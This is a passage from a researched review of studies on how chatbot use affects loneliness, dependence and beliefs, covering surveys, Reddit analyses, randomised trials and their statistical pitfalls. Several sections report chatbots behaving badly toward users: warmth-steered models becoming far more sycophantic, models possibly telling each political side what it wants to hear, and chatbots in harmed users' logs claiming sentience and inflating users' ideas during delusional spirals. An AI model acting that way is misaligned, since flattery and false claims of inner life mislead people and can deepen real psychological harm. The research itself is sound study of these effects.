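*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) retained a larger share of a much smaller sample. It followed up 149 American adults who had completed a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024. During the experiment, 89 of them had used an assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day to talk about things such as stress and personal struggles, while the other 60 had used AI as they normally would. A year later, 114 of the 149 answered another survey.

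| Average score | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 | Share of people whose score rose from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated dependence on AI (5–20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 | 41% |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1–5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 | 34% |
| Negative attitudes to AI (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 | 23% |

Average dependence rose by 0.86 points over about 14 months, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4 points. That is less than one step on one of the five questions, and the final average was still near the bottom of the scale. But only 41% of people had a higher score at the end, so those people's scores must have risen by an average of at least 0.86/0.41, or about 2.1 points.

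Participants' views of AI became both less positive and less negative. The questions were about AI in general, not how much participants enjoyed their conversations, so this change may not match the pattern Kirk and colleagues looked for, in which people want a chatbot more while liking it less. AI may simply have become ordinary, so that people relied on it more while feeling less hope and less fear about it.

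The 35 people who dropped out were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. But dropouts cannot account for the whole increase in dependence. Both groups had similar dependence scores early on, about one point above the minimum. Even if everyone who left had fallen to the minimum, the average for all 149 people would still have risen by about 0.4 points.

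The lack of a comparison group matters more. Chatbots improved greatly during that year, and other people's use of them may have made reliance seem more normal. Participants' mental-health reports also changed. In 2025, 25 people reported a condition after reporting none at the start, while only two who had reported one no longer did. Comparing the two groups from the original experiment does not solve the problem, because both used AI. A year later, the group with assigned chatbots scored 7.06 on dependence and the other group scored 6.58, a difference that chance could explain. With so few people, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more.

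Suh and colleagues' main finding was that people who gave any social reason for using AI in August 2024, such as relieving loneliness, scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later than people who gave none. This might help a company decide which users to monitor, but it does not show that problematic use grew. The researchers measured it only in 2025, and the same people might already have scored half a point higher in 2024.

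### When a company changes the chatbot

People in a panel change their use of chatbots for their own reasons, and those reasons may also affect how they feel. A natural experiment avoids part of this problem by studying a change that users did not choose, such as a chatbot update on a known date. Private troubles such as breakups are unlikely to affect thousands of users in the same week, so they can't easily explain a sudden change across all of them.

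Harvard's *Chatbot attachment issues* describes how Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied two such updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, including for adults outside Italy, after Italy's data-protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found colder than its predecessor, GPT-4o. The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, and classified the emotions in posts from the 30 days before and after each update.

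The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after the Replika update and from 20% to 33% after GPT-5. Posts that expressed sadness or anger about a loss also became more common, and some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20% of the posts about loss on the Replika forum and 15% of those on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words like "depressed" or "suicide", though these words do not amount to a diagnosis.

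The timing is good evidence that the updates caused the outcry, and the grief suggests that some users were already attached. Neither shows that months of use had made them lonelier, or how they felt once the anger had passed. Replika users do seem to have had closer relationships with their AI. In one study described in the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, they felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant felt closer to people. But this closeness can't be assumed to explain all of the larger rise among Replika users, because the companies also handled the updates differently. Replika removed a feature without warning, whereas OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance. OpenAI also later brought GPT-4o back as an option, as The Decoder reports, so ChatGPT users did not all face a permanent loss.

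### Posts and the people who write them

De Freitas and colleagues compared posts before and after each update, but these may not have come from the same people. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts in the month before an update, of which 130 are negative. The next month, its regular members write exactly the same number of posts in the same mood, but x additional negative posts appear. The negative share reaches 38% when

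(130 + x)/(1,000 + x) = 0.38,

which gives x ≈ 403. Those posts could come from 403 newcomers who joined to complain, or from 40 people who each posted about ten times. In either case, the rise from 13% to 38% would not mean that the forum's regular members had become unhappier. About 194 extra posts per 1,000 would produce the ChatGPT result.

The grief in individual posts is real, but the percentages do not measure how many users felt it. De Freitas also notes that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users. To find out how individuals changed, researchers could select everyone who posted in the month before an update, compare each person's posts before and after, and count each person once. This would exclude newcomers and stop a few prolific writers from dominating the result. It would still miss people who stopped posting, whether because they were devastated or had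 lost interest.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) comes closer to following individuals. According to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, an account from the Finnish research institute HIIT, the researchers compared Replika users on Reddit with similar users over time. Replika users' posts came to focus more on their relationships, but also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts.

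The simplest comparison of this kind subtracts one group's change from the other's. If the share of posts showing signs of loneliness rises from 10% to 16% among chatbot users and from 10% to 12% among similar people who don't use it, the estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. The comparison group accounts for events that affect everyone, but the estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot.

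That assumption is doubtful for AI companions. The researchers also interviewed 18 users, who often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. Someone who starts using Replika as their marriage begins to fail may get worse for months, making Replika look harmful, while someone who starts at their lowest point may recover anyway, making it look helpful. Matching people on their earlier posts can't fully solve this, because a person may download the app before posting about the marriage. Researchers can avoid the problem by intervening themselves, as in a four-week experiment with 12,365 French adults that Fortune (2026) describes.

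## Randomised trials that assign or withdraw AI use

Most trials of AI use give every participant a chatbot and randomise which kind they get or what they discuss with it. A few take AI away from existing users or assign some participants a different activity. The comparison group matters as much as the randomisation, because a trial in which everyone uses a chatbot can show that a warm chatbot does more harm than a cool one, but not whether either is worse than no chatbot.

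### Nine versions of ChatGPT

The four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had nine conditions, combining three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal and non-personal). Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, and 981 remained at the end, or about 109 per condition. These participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average.

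In the first version of the results, from March 2025, voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though less so among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. These estimates controlled for how long each person used ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues, who analysed the same trial, linked voice to better emotional well-being only after controlling for time spent.

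In the revised version of October 2025, Fang and colleagues no longer found a significant effect of any condition, although people who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse. The assignments did change the conversations, so the trial compared different experiences.

Participants were also slightly less lonely on average at the end than at the start, but people who join a study when they feel low may feel better a month later with or without ChatGPT.

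### Adjusting for time spent

Comparing voice and text users who spent the same time with ChatGPT can mislead, because the assigned condition probably affected how long people talked. Average daily use ranged from 4.35 to 6.16 minutes between conditions. Adjusting for something that the treatment changes can make an effect appear where none exists.

Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness but makes everyone talk two minutes longer a day. In each group, half the participants happen to have a bad month, which makes them lonelier and makes them use the chatbot more.

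| | Normal month | Bad month |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | 4 minutes a day, loneliness 1.5 | 6 minutes a day, loneliness 2.5 |
| **Voice** | 6 minutes a day, loneliness 1.5 | 8 minutes a day, loneliness 2.5 |

Both groups average 2.0 on loneliness, so comparing them directly correctly shows no effect. But among people who talked for six minutes a day, text users score 2.5 and voice users 1.5, because the text users are having a bad month and the voice users are not. An analyst who compared people with equal use would wrongly conclude that voice reduces loneliness by one point.

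In an ordinary linear regression, the size of the distortion is exact:

adjusted effect = total effect − a × k.

Here a is the number of minutes a day that the treatment adds, and k is the difference in loneliness per extra minute among people in the same condition. In the example, a is 2 and k is 0.5, so the false effect is −1. If a were 1.8 (the widest gap between Fang and colleagues' conditions) and k were 0.03, a treatment with no effect would seem to reduce loneliness by about 0.05 points. Heavier users in the trial were lonelier, so k was positive, and the adjustment would have made any condition that increased use look better than it was. This may be why the benefits of voice appeared in March and were gone by October.

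Researchers could still test whether voice would be better for people who spent the same time on it, but they would have to assign the time as well, for instance by capping some participants at five minutes a day.

A similar problem affects emotional dependence, which Fang and colleagues first measured after a week of use. Suppose voice raised dependence by 0.2 points in the first week and the difference stayed at 0.2 through week four. If each extra point in week one predicts 0.8 extra points in week four, adjusting for the first measurement leaves an apparent effect of only 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04. The adjustment would remove four-fifths of a real effect because the effect arose before the first measurement.

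Journalists paid more attention to the link between heavy use and loneliness. Fortune (2025) opened its report with "ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier." The table above shows how this link could arise even if chatbots don't make anyone lonelier. In each row, the heavier users are lonelier although the chatbot has no effect on them. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study would not remove the link, because the bad month came after that measurement. Heavy use may still do harm, but this trial can't show that it does. It also can't rule out stronger effects from an hour of use a day, because few participants came close to that.

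### A dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot showed a single trait, "relationship-seeking", which includes joking, claiming feelings or experiences, confiding in the user and showing a personal interest in them. Written instructions can make a model behave this way, but a user can persuade the model to stop, so the researchers changed its internal calculations instead.

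As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers collected pairs of replies in which one sought a relationship and the other kept its distance. They then trained a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, that made the first kind of reply more likely when added to the activations and the second kind more likely when subtracted. During the trial, the model, a version of Meta's Llama, worked with

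activations + λv,

where v is the steering vector and λ is the setting of the dial. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold and formal. When simulated users asked it to change its manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Models that relied on written instructions moved by about four points.

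Increasing λ to make the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what they wanted to hear. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial only used values from −1 to 1, but its warmer models probably still agreed with people more, so some of the effects attributed to warmth may be effects of sycophancy.

The study randomly assigned each participant to one of five warmth settings, to either emotional topics or debates about British policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. The 2,028 people in the main trial talked to the model for five to ten minutes at a time. Another 1,506 had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. The headline results compare the two warm settings with the two cool ones, so the differences combine any effect of making the model warmer with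 any effect of making it cooler.

### A month with a warm model

In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session, while those of the cool ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people getting used to a cool model. People never rated the warm models significantly more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that preferences from single conversations, which AI companies often use to train models, overstate how much people will like a warm model later.

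Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with warm models were about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and felt 10 points better understood, than people with cool models. Sadness rose in both groups, but faster with warmer models, by an extra 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ. The difference between the middle of the cool range and the middle of the warm range therefore grew by about 0.9 points a week, or 2.7 points from the first Friday to the last. In the final week, the question referred to a permanent goodbye for everyone, so that change alone cannot explain the faster rise with warm models. But people with warm models may have reacted more strongly to the ending rather than growing more attached each week.

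Conversation topic affected reliance more than the model's manner did. People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, while a warmer manner added only 2.7 points. The gap between topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the last. Some of this difference comes from the questions themselves. They asked whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice, and people who discuss policy have less advice to act on.

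Most effects, including engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship, peaked at λ = 0.5 rather than at the warmest setting, which people seemed to find excessive. A trial that compared only an ordinary model with a very warm one could therefore suggest that warmth hardly matters. Commercial models are close to the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models, and the median one released in 2025 was about as warm as their own model at λ = 0.28. Scores were rising by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale, and one unit of λ corresponded to about 2.4 points, so at that pace the typical model would reach λ = 0.5 during 2026.

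The results of the goodbye test were less clear. People were most likely to say goodbye to moderately warm models, but the warm and cool groups did not differ significantly overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. Of those, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings. People may therefore say goodbye to warm models out of affection, but to cold ones out of something closer to awkwardness.

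Warmth affected goodbyes after a month but had no significant effect on them after a single session. Warm models also raised people's interest in seeking AI companionship by 5.8 points after a month, again with no significant effect after a single session. This suggests that the effects need repeated contact to develop. However, the single-session group was smaller, so the effects could be the same in both groups even though they were significant in only one. Directly testing the difference between the two effects would give stronger evidence.

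### No benefit, compared with what?

Compared with the cool models, the warm ones raised people's mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points, but this effect shrank over the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being) or social health (loneliness and social contact). For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average benefit or harm from warmth over four weeks is very unlikely.

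Four weeks of daily AI conversations may still have had an effect, because the warm and cool groups would have matched even if the conversations had made everyone slightly lonelier. Only the single-session group had almost no contact with the researchers' model, and people were not randomly assigned to it. Compared with that group, people who talked about policy every day ended the month with better emotional health, while those who talked about their feelings ended it about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could spend on something more useful. The result could also reflect differences between people who sign up for a month of daily sessions and people who sign up for a single session.

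In the main trial, which assigned topics at random, emotional conversations left people slightly worse off than policy debates, by 0.06 standard deviations. This is better evidence, but it still compares two uses of AI.

### Two weeks without AI

People who have never used a chatbot are becoming hard to find, and they may be unusual. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by taking AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. Both groups had agreed to give up AI and installed the same blocking software, so they differed mainly in how long they went without AI.

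The software, a Chrome browser extension, blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from a phone. It could not detect use of other assistants' phone apps, so the researchers relied on participants to report it.

Of these people, 84.4% used ChatGPT most often for productivity. About four in five had used AI for social purposes at some time, but only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore mainly tests whether ordinary, practical use affects people's social lives.

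| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No, but close |
| Time spent socialising, from daily surveys | +0.13 | Not on average, but the gap grew over time |
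| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the ban | −0.16 | Yes |

An effect of −0.10 is small. Giving up AI would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The p-value was 0.028, meaning that if giving up AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. Results that only just reach significance tend to overstate the true effect, which could easily be half this size. Giving up AI had no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being, either during the ban or afterwards.

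Their accounts suggest how this happened. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group about their social lives, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement and 42.3% little or no change. In 18.8% of answers, people said they had sought more contact in general. In 7.7%, they mentioned turning to others for things they would otherwise have asked AI, such as recipes from relatives or ideas from colleagues. A few also mentioned having fewer distractions.

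Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation and found that people who socialised more after one week were less lonely at the end, as were those who found their social contact more satisfying. But the trial randomised only the ban, not the socialising. Someone who makes a new friend in the first week may both go out more and feel less lonely, whether or not they have given up AI. This analysis has the same weakness as the adjustment for minutes in the ChatGPT trial, and the researchers label it exploratory.

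People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from the ban, while their usual daily time on AI made no difference. If account age is in standard deviations, the estimates imply that loneliness fell by about 0.21 among people with accounts one standard deviation older than average and hardly changed among those with accounts one standard deviation newer. Long use may gradually replace habits of asking other people. But account age was not randomised, and people who joined early also differ from those who joined late, perhaps in their jobs or their interest in technology.

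### After the ban ended

Two weeks later, loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations lower in the group that had given up AI for longer. This does not show that the benefit grew, because fewer people answered the follow-up, its analysis used a different statistical model, and both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects could be equal.

It is also unclear whether the ban had a lasting benefit, because the two-week group may have kept using AI less after it ended. That group still reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group. Usage records from the 326 people who shared them also showed less use in the two-week group, but the difference was not significant. If the group did keep using AI less, its lower loneliness could be an effect of current use rather than a lasting effect of the ban.

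At the follow-up, the two-week group also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the ban. These effects might take time to develop, but they appeared only in a later survey with fewer people, so they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and everyone who took part in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who felt unable to cope without it would surely have been among the least likely to accept, so the trial provides little evidence about the users whose dependence would worry a company most.

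### Who is left at the end

Random assignment balances the people who start a trial. If some leave, the rest may no longer be comparable. Take the imaginary voice and text groups again, with 100 people each, half of whom have a bad month. Everyone in the text group stays, but 20 of the 50 voice users who are having a bad month grow tired of talking and quit. The remaining voice users have an average loneliness of

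(30 × 2.5 + 50 × 1.5)/80 ≈ 1.88,

compared with 2.0 for text. Voice seems to have helped, although all it did was drive away lonely people.

The ChatGPT trial was vulnerable to this because its final analysis included only 39% of the people who enrolled. Some left, and the researchers excluded others after randomisation. Kirk and colleagues kept far more of their participants, with 1,820 of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation reaching the final session, and the losses did not differ between groups. They paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for completed weeks, and allowed one missed session a week.

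In the trial that took AI away, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the ban, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. The one-day group may have had less reason to feel committed to the study because they could earn a bonus of only $5.71 for going without AI, while the two-week group could earn $80.

How much could this matter? Treat the effect on loneliness as a simple difference of −0.10 among people who stayed. With about 14% missing from the two-week group and 26% from the one-day group, the difference among everyone would be

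−0.10 + 0.14g₁₄ − 0.26g₁,

where g₁₄ is how much lonelier the people who left the two-week group were than those who stayed in it, and g₁ is the same quantity for the one-day group. If leavers were alike in both groups, they would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed to cancel the effect, which is hard to believe. But people may have left the groups for different reasons. If those who quit the long ban felt isolated without AI and were 0.25 standard deviations lonelier, while those who quit the one-day group were busy with friends and 0.25 less lonely, the effect would disappear.

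Zhao and colleagues assumed that missing answers could be predicted, apart from chance, from the answers people did give. They also gave more weight to people who resembled those who had left, and got similar results. Both methods help if the lonelier people among those who left had already seemed lonelier in earlier surveys. Neither can account for changes in someone's life after their last answer. Only 442 of the 625 participants remained at the follow-up (76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group), so the evidence for the larger effect at that point is weaker.

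Some people stayed in the study but broke the ban. Of the people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% had no detected or admitted lapse. The main analysis rightly kept the others in their randomly assigned group, since removing them would have left only the people who found it easy to stop. Their lapses probably made the measured effect smaller. If the people who lapsed gained nothing, the effect among those who complied would be about 0.10/0.81, or 0.12 standard deviations.

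### Journals, word games and strangers

Trials can also measure what a chatbot adds by giving the comparison group something else to do. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 students in their first term of university. Every day for two weeks, one group texted another new student chosen at random, a second chatted with a supportive AI "friend" and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups.

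Without the journal group, the 2% fall might have looked like a small benefit of the chatbot, just as the slight fall in the ChatGPT trial might look like a benefit of ChatGPT. A trial can also find no effect because its questionnaire is too crude, or because two weeks is too short for loneliness to change. Loneliness did change measurably in two weeks among the students who texted each other, so neither problem explains why the chatbot had no effect.

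Both kinds of texting involved about eight to ten messages a day, so the students did not ignore the chatbot. But the human partner was a new student on the same campus, and the pair might also have met for coffee or discovered that they shared a class. The trial therefore shows that the human partner was more helpful overall, but it does not show whether the same words comfort people more when a human writes them. The chatbot also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer models have long surpassed.

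*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared a companion chatbot with word games and found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships after 21 days. With 183 participants, it could easily have missed a small effect. If the two groups were equal in size, a difference in final scores would have to be about 0.3 standard deviations to reach significance in a simple comparison, which is three times the effect of the AI ban on loneliness. Adjusting for earlier scores would lower that threshold, but probably not to 0.1.

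### Telling people to confide

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-week Microsoft experiment whose participants answered another survey a year later. The experiment compared people asked to confide in an assigned chatbot with people who used AI as usual, balancing the groups on gender, earlier AI use and mental-health conditions. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more in the group asked to confide, which at first looks like strong evidence of growing attachment.

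The study expressed each change as a percentage of the starting score on a scale from 1 to 5, so the result does not mean that a third of people became attached. If one group's average rose from 2.0 to 2.8 and the other's from 2.0 to 2.14, the increases would be 40% and 7%, which differ by 33 percentage points. The difference on the scale itself would be 0.66 points, which is noticeable but much less dramatic. Percentages also exaggerate changes near the bottom of the scale, where a step from 1 to 2 counts as a rise of 100%.

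The two groups' attachment ratings may also not be comparable, because the first group rated their attachment to the chatbot they had been given and the second rated their attachment to AI in general. People may find it easier to feel attached to something specific. The suggested activities included building a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot, so some participants may have reported attachment because they had followed the instructions. About a quarter of those who began the study dropped out, although Chandra and colleagues report that the remaining groups were still balanced on the recorded traits.

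The comparison can therefore show what happens when researchers ask people to confide in a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about people who gradually start doing so unprompted.

### What the trials show about dependence

The trials measured different things, and only some of them measured dependence.

| Trial | What differed between groups | Evidence about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and type of conversation | No significant effect on questionnaire scores |
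| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | More sadness at parting with warm models; more reliance with emotional topics |
| Chandra and colleagues | Asked to confide, or usual AI use | More reported attachment, with different questions for each group |
| Zhao and colleagues | AI ban of 14 days or one | No significant effect on problematic use at follow-up |
| UBC | Student, chatbot or journal | Measured loneliness, not dependence |

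The best evidence suggests that a chatbot's manner can make people more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues' trial was large, kept most of its participants and found a consistent pattern across several measures. Fang and colleagues found no such effect of an engaging voice in their ChatGPT trial, but the two results are compatible because a livelier voice is a much milder change than a model built to seek a relationship. The measures also differed. Most people in the ChatGPT trial scored near the bottom of the dependence scale, whereas Kirk and colleagues' rating from 0 to 100 of how sad someone feels about one parting can pick up smaller differences.

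Attachment and harm did not occur together in these trials. Warm models made people sadder to leave them but not measurably lonelier. Giving up AI made people slightly less lonely, although most of them had used it mainly for practical tasks. A company that monitored only emotional attachment could miss this effect, because those users might never express affection to the assistant.

The results of the ban also cast some doubt on the idea that heavy use causes loneliness. If each extra minute with ChatGPT made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping, but they did not. The test is imperfect because people estimated their own daily use and everyone in the trial used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Still, the result fits the simpler explanation that lonely people use chatbots more.

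Most participants could also stop when paid to. Even if everyone who left the study early is counted as having failed, 214 of the 306 people in the two-week group (70%) appear to have gone without AI for the full period. Most of these users were therefore not dependent in the sense of being unable to stop, though they may have missed AI badly. Researchers can measure this during a ban by asking people every day how much they want the assistant back, which is more direct than asking someone who still has it to imagine losing it.

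## Shifts in beliefs, advice-seeking and decisions

Most long trials of chatbots have measured feelings such as attachment and loneliness. It is harder to study whether months of use also change what people think about politics, morality or AI itself. Researchers often measure an opinion just before and just after one conversation, but this misses belief drift, in which no single conversation changes the belief noticeably. Decisions are slightly easier to study, because researchers can ask people whom they would turn to for advice and what they did with the advice they got.

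### What would count as belief drift

To show that an assistant causes belief drift, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question several times. Two rounds can show that a belief has changed, but not whether it changed after one memorable conversation or a little every week. With three or more rounds, researchers can begin to distinguish gradual changes from sudden ones.

To measure how an assistant changes beliefs, researchers would need a comparison group exposed to the same news. If electricity prices go up, for example, support for nuclear power may grow whether or not people use an assistant. Researchers should assign the assistant at random, because people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may already be changing their minds. Some participants should have no assistant, since a trial that only compared two versions would miss any effect on beliefs that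 both share.

Finally, researchers should ask about people's beliefs again some weeks after the last conversation. Immediately afterwards, the arguments are fresh, and some people give the answer they think the researchers want. A difference that disappears within two weeks suggests that the assistant influenced people's answers without changing their views for long. Such a short-lived effect could still matter for someone who uses the assistant every day, because it never has time to fade, so beliefs are worth measuring both during use and after it.

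### What one conversation leaves behind

Research on whether AI persuasion lasts usually starts from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). It reported that a single conversation with an AI model produced a lasting reduction in people's belief in conspiracy theories, which have a reputation for being hard to change. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) found that models can also shift political opinions substantially when researchers instruct them to persuade.

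Neither result provides much evidence about ordinary use. In a persuasion experiment, the model argues for one conclusion on a subject the researchers care about. Ordinary users ask about things like recipes, spreadsheets and news stories, and the assistant usually isn't arguing for any conclusion. Any effect on their beliefs is likely to be much weaker, and it may not be in the same direction each time.

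Whether weak pushes add up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose each conversation moves a belief by s points, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. After n conversations the total shift is

s(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r),

which levels off at s/(1 − r). Take a user who has one conversation a day, each worth 0.2 points. If 40% of any shift remains after 30 days, r is about 0.97 and the total levels off at about 6.6 points. If only 5% remains after 30 days, it levels off at about 2 points. If nothing fades, the belief moves by 73 points in a year.

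A follow-up to one persuasive conversation estimates r only for that kind of shift. A ten-point change after a lively debate may fade faster or slower than a 0.2-point nudge that the user never noticed. The formula also assumes that every conversation pushes in the same direction. If nothing fades but the directions are random, 100 conversations typically produce a total shift of 0.2 × √100 = 2 points, compared with 20 if they all push the same way. Even a perfect follow-up of one conversation can't show which case applies, because that depends on what the assistant does in the other 99.

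### Which influence is objectionable

A change of opinion may benefit a user, but the size of the change doesn't show whether it did. Two users' ratings of a tax could move by the same amount, one because the user learned how the tax works and the other because the user read a statistic that the assistant invented. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge such changes without first agreeing on which opinions are correct.

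Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls as the standard for judging whether an AI's influence on opinion is legitimate. In a deliberative poll, organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views on a set of proposals, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. The organisers then ask for their views again. Hewitt and colleagues reason that people who change their minds this way have mostly done so for reasons they accept. If talking to an AI moves average opinion in the same directions, that is some evidence that its influence is legitimate.

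One experiment involved 4,088 Americans and six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. It used 65 proposals from four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic with a model for about ten minutes, and the rest chatted about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

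The models' effects on average opinion were positively associated with the effects of the original polls. This association was absent among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

About 44% of those who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings on the political questions moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That figure is hard to interpret by itself because it counts movement in either direction. If each answer contained random error with a standard deviation of 0.83 points, a person's two answers would differ by 0.94 points on average even if nobody had changed their mind. The comparison with the travel group is more informative, and it showed that discussing a topic shifted opinions.

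The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the original deliberative polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly after those conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told each side what it wanted to hear, but they did not test this. An assistant could therefore shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls did without bringing opponents' views any closer together.

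The standard also compares only where opinions end up, not how they got there. A model that argued for wind power with false statistics would do well if deliberation had also increased support for wind power. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar shifts can have different causes, and they do not recommend training models to match the polls. A model might also be right to differ from an outdated poll. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

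Because participants gave their second ratings immediately after a single conversation, the experiment can't show whether any of the changes lasted. But researchers could apply the same standard to opinions that shift over six months, if a recent deliberative poll covered the same questions.

### Beliefs about AI consciousness

Some of the best evidence that repeated use changes users' beliefs is about their beliefs about AI. At the end of their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether AI is actually conscious, feels emotions, is aware of itself and experiences pleasure and pain. People who had talked to warm models scored 4.93 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who had talked to cool ones. Most participants still doubted that AI is conscious.

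The trial resembles everyday influence more than a debate does, because it was not designed to persuade anyone that AI is conscious. The warm models joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences, and their users became more inclined to believe that AI systems in general have an inner life. Because users were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to the models.

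But the researchers asked these questions only once, at the end, so they could only compare groups, not measure how individuals changed. The result can't show whether the belief grew week by week or formed in the first few days, as participants' sense of the model as a friend seems to have done. It also can't show whether warm models raised the belief, cool models lowered it, or both.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the shift requires repeated contact, because they found no significant difference among people who had a single conversation. But those people answered about a month after their only conversation, while the main group answered at the end of a month of daily ones. A single conversation might have had an effect that faded before anyone measured it, and the effect of 20 conversations might fade too. Asking both groups again a month after their last conversation would separate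 the effect of repetition from that of recency.

### Delusions in long chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) documents much more extreme changes of belief. It analyses 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations, mostly with ChatGPT running on GPT-4o, of 19 people who reported psychological harm. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

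The researchers defined 28 features of messages and used a language model to label the messages that had them. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely than usual to express romantic interest in return and to imply that it was sentient.

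The study's percentages for these 19 people cannot show how common delusions are among users or how likely long use is to cause them, because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Moore and colleagues found participants by advertising for people whom chatbots might have harmed, through referrals from journalists, and through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such people.

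It also lacks a comparison with heavy users who came to no harm. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed at some point to have feelings or otherwise implied that it was sentient. The length of the logs could explain this, since they averaged about 20,000 messages, roughly half of them from the chatbot. A claim that a chatbot made only once in every 1,000 replies would almost certainly appear somewhere in a log that long. To find out which features predict harm, researchers would need equally long logs from people who were not harmed.

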